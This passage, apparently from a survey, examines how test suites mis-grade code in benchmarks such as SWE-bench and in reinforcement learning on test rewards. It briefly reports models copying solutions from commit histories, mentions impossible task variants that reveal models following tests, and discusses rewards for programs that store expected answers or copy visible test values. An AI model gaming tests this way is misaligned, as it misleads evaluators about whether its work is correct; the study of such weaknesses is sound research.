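| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

Qwen3-32B, the best of the 19 models, nearly matched the experts when it could write 20 inputs, but it was far behind when it had to find the fault in a given program. The experts scored 37 points higher when they saw the program than when they wrote a single general input, while both models in the table scored slightly lower. The fault-finding task used a selected subset of the wrong programs, so the models' small declines may not be real, but they clearly gained much less than the experts. The experts' scores come from two people and 20 problems.

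Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, offer a way to choose the wrong programs. For each problem, they make a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test, and enter 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. One of their examples looks like this:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
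| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *rank* of such a matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a sum of multiples of the others. Here it is 3, because program 3's row repeats program 2's and the remaining rows are independent. Counting columns instead of rows gives the same rank, so three tests can stand in for all four. The column for test 3 is the sum of the first two, so tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough. Any program that fails a test in the full suite also fails at least one of these three, and programs that fail different tests in the full suite still get different results.

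The rank is therefore an upper limit on the number of tests needed for the known wrong programs. If the aim is only to reject those programs, fewer tests may be enough. Here, tests 3 and 4 together reject all four. The rank also does not measure how many tests would catch an error that nobody has submitted yet.

For each problem, Luo and colleagues keep a number of wrong programs equal to the rank, and search for a set whose failures overlap as little as possible. Suppose one program fails tests 1 and 2, a second fails only test 1, and a third fails only test 2. The rank is 2. If the benchmark kept the first two programs, a suite containing only test 1 would score 100% but miss the third program. Minimizing overlap avoids this by keeping the second and third.

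The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs. In a trial on 100 problems, tests generated by one method rejected almost all the wrong programs in an unfiltered collection but little more than half of those in TC-Bench. This drop does not measure the effect of the rank method alone, because part of it comes from an earlier filter that removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests.

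### Who decides the expected result

A complete test consists of an input and the right output. A model can often propose a useful input without solving the task, but to give the output it has to solve the task for that input, and it may make the same mistake as the program under test. This is called the *oracle problem*. Luo and colleagues compared five ways of handling it, and the table shows their results with Claude Sonnet 4. A test is valid if all eight of their correct programs for the problem pass it, and only valid tests count towards the last column.

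| Source of the expected result | Valid tests | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes it (CRUX) | 32.9% | 23.7% |
| Majority vote of programs by the model (PSEUDO) | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| A slow but simple program by the model (ALGO) | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| A correct solution (LiveCodeBench method) | 55.5% | 62.1% |
| A correct solution (HardTests method) | 71.6% | 63.0% |

The methods also generate inputs differently, so the oracle does not explain the whole gap. But for every model in the study's main comparison, the best method used a correct solution as the oracle. Ma and colleagues found similar results when models wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs. These suites often rejected fewer than 60% of wrong programs, and the models' own solutions passed them easily.

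A majority vote works only if the programs make different mistakes, and in MBPP's task 11 they did not. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a related method that checks generated tests against several candidate programs and keeps the tests that agree with them. This avoids using the program under test as its own oracle, a problem the paper calls "circularity of error", but the tests and programs can still agree because they share a misunderstanding.

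A correct solution may return an output for an input that the task does not allow, so its output alone does not make a test valid. EvalPlus uses contracts for this reason. Luo and colleagues found that using more correct programs filtered out more bad tests, but that good tests were lost when slow programs timed out on demanding inputs. They therefore chose their eight programs from those whose running times fell in the lowest fifth of the range between the fastest and the slowest. This group included most of the correct submissions.

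### Tests written after faulty code

Many test-generation tools show the model the program it is supposed to test. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of this on 11 models, using tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. When the prompt contained only the task description, about 72% of the generated tests were correct on average. Adding a correct program raised this only to 73.9%, while adding a faulty one lowered it to 47.1%.

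They found a difference in the same direction on real software, where models that saw the corrected code wrote tests that caught 13.5% of the bugs, compared with 7.1% for models that saw the faulty code. This comparison covers only 41 bugs, which the team selected from nearly 1,000 because the models could write correct tests for them.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied five newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten programs per task. Where possible, the researchers kept one faulty program per task, the one that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests. The model then wrote tests either in the same conversation, after the faulty program, or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written after the program caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written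 independently.

The independent suites were not larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone, and these caught more faults than the 7,789 it wrote when it saw the code and had to check its own tests in a second step. Coverage did not explain the difference either, since most suites ran more than 95% of the code's lines. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing the tests did not close the gap.

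Konstantinou and colleagues then distinguished *triggering* a fault from *detecting* it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently. It detects the fault if the faulty program fails the test and the reference solution passes. In the leap-year example, 1900 triggers the fault in the program that accepts every fourth year. But if the model was given that program and wrote "yes" as the expected output, the faulty program passes the test and the correct one fails.

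Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. This suggests that seeing the code helped models find inputs that trigger faults but led them to write wrong expected results. The researchers did not check the expected results directly, but neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the difference.

The danger is smaller when a correct solution computes the expected outputs, because the model then supplies only the inputs. A developer who asks a model to test code the model has just written usually has no such solution.

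### Human errors and model errors

Test suites can also catch some kinds of mistakes better than others. Ma and colleagues report that suites built mainly with language models missed far more errors in human programs than in programs by models. Human errors were more varied than the models' errors, which clustered together. For example, human contestants who write in C++ often choose a number type that is too small for large values. Python's integers do not overflow, so tests designed around models' Python programs might never include a number large enough to expose this mistake.

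A test suite built around human submissions may miss mistakes that contestants rarely make but language models might, such as solving a more common version of the problem. TestCase-Eval, TC-Bench and Ma and colleagues' collection all use human errors, so a suite could do well on all three and still be poor at grading language models.

So far the evidence for this is indirect. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, tests chosen because they caught other models' errors rejected more of GPT-4's wrong programs than tests chosen with mutants did, but the experiment did not include human errors. Huang and colleagues used real model errors rather than mutants for a similar reason.

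Tests based on human mistakes can still catch many model errors. LeetCode's tests caught many that LiveCodeBench's had missed. When Ma and colleagues replaced LiveCodeBench's tests with SAGA's, which draw on human submissions, the models' average score fell by a relative 9.6%. These comparisons cannot measure how many model errors such tests still miss, so using wrong programs from both humans and models would be safer.

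### Test suites for whole applications

Most of these studies cover short programs. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, asked coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, to write complete test suites for 165 open-source command-line applications. The agents received a detailed specification but not the application or its tests. The team built the benchmark as follows:

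1. *Write the specification.* A coding agent described every behaviour that the application's reference test suite checks. The median suite had 679 tests.
2. *Break one requirement at a time.* For each mutant, an agent changed the application so that it violated one requirement and failed a particular reference test.
3. *Narrow the fault.* Agents revised the mutants so that few other tests would fail. In the end, 73% of the mutants failed exactly one reference test.
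4. *Correct the specification.* Agents wrote trial programs and tests from it, and the team used them to find and fix unclear or contradictory passages.

The table shows the results for four of the six models. The last column gives the share of reference tests that passed when the same model wrote the application from the specification.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants caught | Cost per test suite | Reference tests passed by its own program |
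|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | $0.14 | 66.8% |

Wrong expected results do little to explain why the tests missed so many mutants, since nearly all of the best models' tests were valid. To check this, the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the application, which it could run to find the right output for any input. The share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

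The models had mostly failed to try the necessary inputs. For example, the code search tool ast-grep accepts several files at once, but one of its mutants ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the mutant by writing a test with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one. Sol's suites were also about 80% smaller than the reference suites. Opus's suites alone caught 54% of mutants, and adding those of Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to only 59%, so the models missed many of the same mutants.

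The mutants are hard to catch by design, because most break something that only one of hundreds of reference tests checks. A score of 55.5% therefore does not mean the suite would miss nearly half of ordinary bugs. The reference suite catches every mutant only because the team discarded those it missed, so its 100% score does not measure human performance.

The benchmark's specifications were also unusually detailed. On 30 applications with extensive official documentation, Sol caught 25.5% of mutants with the benchmark's specification and 4.0% with the official documentation. Agents may therefore do worse in ordinary projects than the main results suggest.

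### When generated tests are worth using

The strongest argument for generated tests is that good tests written by people are scarce. AtCoder stopped publishing its official tests for new contests in December 2024. Codeforces contestants can try to break one another's programs with new inputs. Hort and Moonen (2025) collected 288,617 successful attempts for 5,578 problems in *Codehacks*, and they note that such edge cases are costly to create by hand. A model can write a whole application's test suite for a few dollars, and even a flawed suite can reveal errors.

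Generated tests have also caught errors that existing suites missed. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues built an agent that imitates Codeforces contestants and looks for inputs that break a given program. Luo and colleagues found that some programs whose only failures on the official tests were wrong answers crashed or timed out on generated tests. The crashes and timeouts continued when they reduced the load on the server, so overload was probably not the cause. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that better tests also helped in training models.

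The case against generated tests is strongest when a model writes the expected results. Two-thirds of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this way for TC-Bench were invalid, and a benchmark that used them unchecked would reject many correct programs. Taking the expected results from a reference solution avoids most of these errors but introduces others. In TestSuiteBench, some of the original reference tests required the application to crash at a particular line of its source code, so a program without the bug would have failed them. The team removed the obvious cases by hand but acknowledges that others may remain.

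These results favour using models to propose inputs and several independent correct programs to supply the outputs. Known wrong programs can then show what the tests still miss. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues) automates this last step. It runs each set of generated tests on correct and wrong solutions and returns the failures to the model, which writes new tests. The method needs both correct and wrong solutions, which are available from contest websites but usually not for new software.

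## Tests taken from real software projects: SWE-bench, 2024–2026

A benchmark built from established software projects can reuse the tests that the projects' developers have already written. SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting website GitHub. A coding agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch that resolves the issue. The reference solution is the developer's own fix, known as the gold patch.

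Most published scores come from one of three related benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How it differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Mostly self-contained bug fixes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93 software developers screened out tasks with unclear issues or unsuitable tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Larger changes, four programming languages, and code that models are less likely to have seen in training |

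OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. A year later, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced Pro, a harder benchmark for models that already scored highly on Verified.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

1. *Apply the patch.* The harness adds the agent's patch to the old version of the project.
2. *Add the developer's tests.* It also adds the changes to test files from the pull request, the set of changes with which the developer resolved the issue. The agent has not seen these tests.
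3. *Run the changed test files.* The harness runs only the test files that the pull request changed, and leaves out the rest of the project's tests.
4. *Read the log.* A parser, a short program with text-matching rules for each project, finds the result of each test in the printed output.
5. *Check two lists.* FAIL_TO_PASS contains tests that failed before the developer's fix and pass after it. PASS_TO_PASS contains tests that passed both before and after. A patch resolves the task if it passes every test on both lists.

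Unlike GenProg, SWE-bench agents cannot run the grading tests while they search for a patch. A wrong patch passes because the tests do not check the behaviour it gets wrong.

### Tests written to confirm one fix

After fixing a bug, a developer writes a test to confirm the fix and keep the bug from coming back. The test has to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. It does not have to distinguish the developer's fix from other attempts, because there are usually none.

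One Django issue concerned escape(), a function that replaces special characters in text with codes. The developer changed the format of its output and updated urlize(), which reverses the codes when it turns web addresses into links. An agent called Trae changed only escape(). The developer's test checked only the output of escape(), so Trae's patch passed even though urlize() was still written for the old format.

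In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how common such gaps are. They altered the gold patches in Verified, using 32 standard mutation rules and a language model, and ran the benchmark's tests on the altered patches. For 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one altered patch passed every test. The language model produced such a patch for 380 tasks, and the mutation rules for only 50. The model had an advantage because it could read the tests and was told to write patches likely to pass them.

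They then examined 77 of these tasks and found four kinds of gap:

| Gap in the tests | Tasks | Example from Django |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 | The fix passes several security settings to a database program, but the test tries only one configuration |
| Part of the changed code never runs | 15 | The fix supports both a custom method and the default one, but the test uses only the custom one |
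| The assertion checks too little | 13 | Looping over a paginator should give Page objects, but the test checks only their contents |
| The test environment is too simple | 6 | The test never runs with a password variable already set |

The 77% figure describes gaps in the tests, and a task's tests can have a gap even if no agent has submitted an incorrect patch that passes because of it. Some altered patches may also be acceptable alternatives, because Li and colleagues relied partly on a language model to remove those equivalent to the gold patch.

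### Different behaviour and wrong behaviour

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's test files, including those SWE-bench leaves out, but ignored tests of coding style and tests with unstable results. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data but apparently did not match the existing decoding function. The test for that function was in a file SWE-bench had not run.

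The team built PatchDiff to find errors that no developer's test covered. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the gold patch and prompts it to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff keeps the test only if one patch passes it all 20 times and the other fails at least once. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

These 260 patches behave differently from the gold patch on some input, but they are not necessarily wrong. The issue may not specify that behaviour, or the gold patch may include a change unrelated to the issue. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of the 260 by hand.

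| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide from the issue and the project | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something that had worked before. For example, the algebra library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that had imaginary coordinates. GenProg's supposed repair of the image library libtiff had similarly removed a safety check.

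A patch for the plotting library Matplotlib was among the 51 undecided cases. The issue reported an error when saving a figure to a file. The agent's patch removed the error, but a figure loaded from the file no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The gold patch kept the canvas accessible, but the issue did not specify whether this was required.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 patches outside the 260 failed the developers' tests, bringing the estimated total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. The paper estimates that these wrong patches inflate the agents' scores by 6.4 points, although its abstract gives 6.2. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 14%. The 11% is also based on counting every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

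The audit found that 29.6% of plausible patches behaved differently from the gold patch, and estimated that about 11% were wrong. Later papers have confused these two results. Li and colleagues, for example, cite the audit as showing that 29.6% of plausible patches are "behaviorally incorrect".

### UTBoost and the figure of 345 wrong patches

New tests can stay in the benchmark and help grade later agents, unlike reading patches by hand. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write such tests. The model chose the files, functions and lines where a test belonged, then wrote it in the style of the project. UTBoost ran the new tests on the gold patch and on patches submitted by agents. If the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate.

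One inadequate test came from seaborn, a library for statistical charts. The issue was a request for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test, which had missing values in both x and y. UTBoost added a test with a missing value only in x, which left the lists with different lengths, and the patch failed.

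| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested tasks found | 23 | 26 |
| Accepted patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Wrong patches caught by the added tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches caught by a corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches caught by either | 176 | 169 |

Thirteen of the under-tested tasks belong to both benchmarks, so there are 36 different tasks. The added tests rejected 28% of the accepted patches for the under-tested tasks in Lite and 16% for those in Verified. These shares cover only tasks that the team had already found under-tested, so they are not error rates for either benchmark as a whole.

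Later papers often quote UTBoost's total of 345 wrong patches, the sum of 176 and 169. The added tests caught 262 of these, and only the corrected parser caught the other 83. Since Lite and Verified share tasks, the total may count some patches twice.

The parser could misread tests whose log entries took up more than one line. In Django's log, a test's name can appear on one line and its description and result on the next, but the parser looked for the name on the line with the result. For one task, it therefore listed "Regression for #9362", part of a description, as a required test. Correcting the parser changed the test lists for more than half the tasks in both benchmarks. As with GenProg's PHP patches, the fault was in the program that read the results.

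The corrections changed the top scores only slightly. On Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with devlo, another agent, which had fallen from 54.2%. UTBoost could find a gap only if an agent had already submitted a patch that exposed it, so it probably missed many gaps.

### How SWE-ABS looks for gaps

A much stricter audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), followed in March and re-tested 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on Verified. GPT-5 writes both the tests and a set of wrong patches, so the method does not depend on agents making mistakes.

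The first stage makes sure that tests run the code affected by the fix:

1. *Write new tests.* The model sees the issue, the gold patch and the developer's tests.
2. *Loosen tests that are too specific.* The model reviews its own tests for details that only the gold patch would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. *Find the affected code.* A technique called program slicing finds lines in the same function or class that influence the changed lines or depend on them.
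4. *Cover what is missing.* The model adds tests for any of these lines that have not yet run.

The second stage looks for wrong patches that still pass:

5. *Write mutants.* The model writes up to two altered versions of the gold patch for each task. They should be wrong but pass the existing tests.
6. *Judge the mutants.* Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the gold patch.
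7. *Correct the tests.* If a mutant judged to be wrong passes, the model writes a test that it fails. If a mutant judged to be equivalent fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One task was to make the astronomy library Astropy ignore capitalization when reading a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. A mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the developer's tests used only the first two spellings.

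| Tests used | Tasks with at least one newly rejected patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests by GPT-5 | 190 | 10.3 points |
| After the first stage | 198 | 11.3 points |
| After both stages | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from the initial tests. The search for unexecuted lines added only one point, and the mutants added about three.

### The Django password example

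Another Django issue concerned the command that opens PostgreSQL's database client. It asked for the password to go to the client through an environment variable, a named setting that one program can hand to another. The gold patch contains these lines:

```python
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

An agent that used Claude 4 Opus wrote this instead:

```python
if passwd:
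    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

Environment variables must be strings, and str() converts the password to one. The original test used the password "secret", which is already a string, so both the gold patch and the agent's patch passed. SWE-ABS added a test with the number 123456 as the password. The gold patch converts it to a string, but the agent's patch leaves it as a number and fails. 25 accepted patches lacked the conversion, including one from the agent at the top of the leaderboard.

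It is less clear that these patches fail to resolve the issue. According to the summary in SWE-ABS, the issue requests a new way of passing the password and does not mention numeric passwords. A careful programmer might add the conversion anyway, but another might reasonably assume that a password is always text. Under Wang and colleagues' standard, this might have been an undecided case.

Other rejections are easier to defend. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. An issue asked Django to show the button to users with permission to add records, instead of those with permission to change them. An agent's patch required both permissions. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them, so the patch passed even though it contradicted the issue.

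### How far the scores fell

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of one another, so small differences in score could change their order.

Weaker models tended to lose a larger share of their accepted patches, as they had on HumanEval. Among models tested with the same simple agent, Claude 4.5 Opus lost 22% and GPT-4o lost 28%.

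The SWE-ABS team also report finding gaps in 251 tasks, 25 times as many as the 10 UTBoost found. This comparison probably understates what UTBoost can do. When Li and colleagues reran UTBoost with a newer model, its tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by an average of 2.4 points, against 0.7 in the SWE-ABS comparison.

The team also tried the method on 150 tasks from Pro. For 97 of them (65%), at least one accepted patch failed the new tests. Pro's tasks are harder than Verified's, but this did not make its tests better. The 65% is not directly comparable with the 50% for Verified, because the Pro sample left out tasks that no agent had solved, and those tasks have no accepted patches that could fail.

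### Whether the new tests reject valid patches

Tests generated from a gold patch can turn the developer's incidental choices into requirements. In one issue, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The developer's fix displayed the data safely and shortened it to 42 characters. SWE-ABS then produced a test that required at most 42 characters, so a patch that displayed 100 would have failed, although the issue only required stopping the crash.

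The team inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found this problem in 53 tasks, and corrected those tests before calculating the main results. When they also calculated the results without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches fell from 2,184 to 1,683 (15.2% of the total), and the average drop in score was 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

The 53 tasks make up about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections, even after the corrections. Some of their tests may therefore still be too strict. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with over-specific tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests rejected.

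To check the votes on equivalence, the team labelled 100 mutants by hand and agreed with the models on 98. This supports using the votes, but the model that generated the mutants had instructions to make each one behave differently from the gold patch, so a judge who always answered "different" might also have agreed with the human labels most of the time. More importantly, the votes only assess whether a mutant behaves differently from the gold patch, which doesn't necessarily make it wrong. When Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches that behaved differently, they could show only 22 of the 77 to be wrong.

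The team also examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes, and 18 as smaller faults, such as a wrong data type. The team had no category for valid patches, so the classification describes the errors but is weak evidence that every rejected patch had one.

Li and colleagues were more cautious with PROBE, which they used to find altered patches that passed and to write tests that reject them. To find tests that depended on the form of the code, they rewrote the gold patches without changing the code's behavior, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. They discarded any test that a rewritten patch failed. A language model then removed more tests that seemed tied to the gold patch. In total, they dropped 23% of the candidate tests and kept 1,014.

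Rewriting the code would not have exposed the pytest problem, because the rewritten patch would still shorten its output to 42 characters. Only the language model's review could have caught it. However, two researchers examined 66 of the rejected patches and judged them all invalid, though the paper later mentions one ambiguous case.

The two sets of tests give quite different scores for the same agents:

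| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |

PROBE's tests rejected 329 of the accepted patches from ten agents, or about 8.5%. This is closer to the earlier audit's 11% than to SWE-ABS's 19.8%, although the agents were different. PROBE may have missed errors that SWE-ABS found, and SWE-ABS may have rejected more valid patches. There is strong evidence that wrong patches account for at least several percentage points of the leading scores, but SWE-ABS's figure of one in five is less certain. The agents' ranking is also uncertain. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code ranks above live-SWE-agent with Gemini under PROBE's tests but below it under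 SWE-ABS's.

### Original tests that reject correct patches

The developers' own tests can also be too strict. OpenAI created Verified partly to remove such tests, but many remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

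The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed. As a model solves more of the sound tasks, faulty ones account for a larger share of its remaining failures. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of all 500.

If no correct patch could pass the tests for those 82 tasks, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score reported at the time. But a model can sometimes pass an over-strict test by making the same choices as the developer. It is more likely to do so if it has seen the developer's fix in training, and OpenAI concluded that such contamination increasingly affected Verified. A higher score on these tasks may therefore come from remembering the fixes rather than from programming better.

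The company recommended Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 tasks, or about 220, are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, so over-strict tests account for only part of the 30%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

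Faulty tasks therefore probably account for part of Pro's apparent difficulty. At the end of 2025, the best agent on Pro's leaderboard had solved 45.9% of the tasks. Some of the remaining tasks were hard, but others may have been impossible to pass without details missing from the description. For example, a test might call a function by the name the original developer gave it, which the agent had no way to know.

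### How a test suite can be both too weak and too strict

A test suite is too weak if it leaves required behaviour unchecked, and too strict if it checks behaviour the task does not require. The two faults often occur together because a developer's test checks one case in detail and leaves out others.

An issue in Astropy shows how this happens. The library's tables of measurements over time have required columns. If a user removed a required column other than the first, the library could report that it expected 'time' but found 'time'. The developer changed the error message to list all the required columns and the ones found. The test removes the second of two required columns and checks that the message matches the developer's version word for word.

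The next table compares the gold patch with two hypothetical ones:

| Patch | Resolves the issue? | Original test |
|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | yes | pass |
| Says "required column 'a' is missing" | yes | fail |
| Uses the developer's wording but lists at most two columns | no | pass |

The last patch would repeat the original fault if three columns were required and the third were missing. The message would list 'time' and 'a' as both the expected columns and the columns found. A test of this case would expose the fault, but the clear message in the second row would still fail the original test.

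Loosening a test can create a new weakness. SWE-ABS describes a generated test for the same issue that originally required an exact message. The revised test looks only for certain words, including "expected", "found" and the names 'time' and 'flux'. It accepts different wordings, but it would also accept a message with the two names swapped.

Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 350 of 500 tasks, but the tests reject 50 of them and accept 70 of the 150 wrong ones:

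| Correction | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 70 | 74% |
| Add tests that reject every wrong patch | 300 | 0 | 60% |
| Remove the requirements that were too strict | 350 | 70 | 84% |
| Both | 350 | 0 | 70% |

The agent's true success rate is 70%. The original score is only four points too high because the errors partly cancel out, while adding tests alone makes the score ten points too low.

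Each audit of SWE-bench corrected mainly one kind of scoring error. The studies that added tests rechecked only patches that had passed, so scores could only fall. OpenAI's audit of Verified examined tasks that a model often failed. Even if every patch that SWE-ABS rejected was wrong, the leading agent's score of 62.2% may be too low, because SWE-ABS did not recheck patches that had failed the original tests.

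A better estimate would require people to judge a sample of both accepted and rejected patches against their issues. Even then, many issues would be too unclear to judge a patch by, as the 51 undecided patches show, so Wang and colleagues recommend a benchmark with clearer issues. Clearer issues would also make passing patches easier to interpret, since an agent that meets a requirement missing from the description may have guessed or remembered it. Some researchers have built impossible variants of SWE-bench tasks, in which the tests contradict the description, so a pass shows that the model followed the tests instead.

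## When the tests become the training reward, 2024–2026

A benchmark uses tests to evaluate a finished model, without changing it. Developers can also run tests on the programs a model writes during training, and adjust the model to write more programs like those that passed. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program checks each answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, DeepSeek-R1 popularized the approach.

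### How a false positive is taught

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of training in four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. *Score.* A script runs the tests and gives each program a reward, usually 1 if it passes all of them and 0 if it doesn't.
3. *Compare.* The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the program's *advantage*.
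4. *Update.* The procedure changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Programs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

MBPP's task 11, whose original tests accept programs that delete every occurrence of a character instead of only the first and last, shows what a false positive does here. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the task:

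| Programs | Number | Advantage with the original tests | Advantage with tests that catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.00 | +2.65 |
| Delete every occurrence | 3 | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| Fail the original tests | 4 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

With the original tests, programs containing the mistake receive three quarters of the positive advantage. In training, rewarding these three wrong programs makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake the next time it attempts the task, whereas in a benchmark they would only inflate the score. Rad and colleagues' equations also imply that among programs with equal rewards, the kind that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. Here the most common kind is wrong, so the model could end up passing the tests every time while no longer writing the correct solution.

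If all eight programs make the mistake, as every solution from Austin and colleagues' model did, they all get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the task, whichever tests the developers use.

Theories of test errors often treat the errors as random. Rad and colleagues assume that the tests accept every right program with one fixed probability and every wrong program with another. As long as the first probability is higher, training improves the model, and the errors mostly slow it down. In the example, the original tests accept the only right program and three of the seven wrong ones. The theory treats this as a 43% chance of passing each time any wrong program appears, so it predicts that the wrong programs will gradually disappear. But the three accepted programs are all of one kind, which always passes, and the other wrong programs never pass,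 so training removes only those others.

### Similarities to genetic programming

Genetic programming also selects programs repeatedly against a fixed set of cases. Rad and colleagues show that its mathematics is similar to that of training on test rewards, since their equation for the training has the form biologists use for natural selection. Under that equation, a kind of program becomes more common if its score is above the group's average and rarer if it is below. In both methods, a wrong program that passes every case scores as high as a correct one.

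If the model cannot write a correct program for a task, training has no correct program to reinforce. GenProg had a similar problem on most of the bugs it was tested on, because its edits could not produce a correct patch.

Unlike evolved programs, a language model starts with what it has learned from code written by people, so even its early attempts usually try to solve the task. An all-or-nothing reward also makes it harder to build up stored answers one at a time, as evolved programs can, because a program that stores one answer out of three still scores 0. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that some developers instead reward the fraction of tests passed. This gives partial credit for each stored answer.

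In genetic programming, the fitness cases define the whole task. A language model also gets a written description, which can include requirements that the tests leave out. The description influences which programs the model writes, but the reward depends only on the tests, so the description doesn't affect which of those programs training reinforces.

The most important difference is that a language model uses the same weights for every task. An evolved program that stores the answers to one problem is useless for any other. If training rewards a model for writing 383 into its Woodall program, the number won't help on other tasks, but copying expected values from visible tests could work on many of them. Shared weights could also make this copying less likely, because tasks with good tests reinforce general solutions.

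### The same model trained on weaker and stronger tests

Several teams now generate tests specifically for training. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a large-scale method, and *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) builds tests from faulty programs and proposes a graded reward meant to tolerate errors in generated tests.

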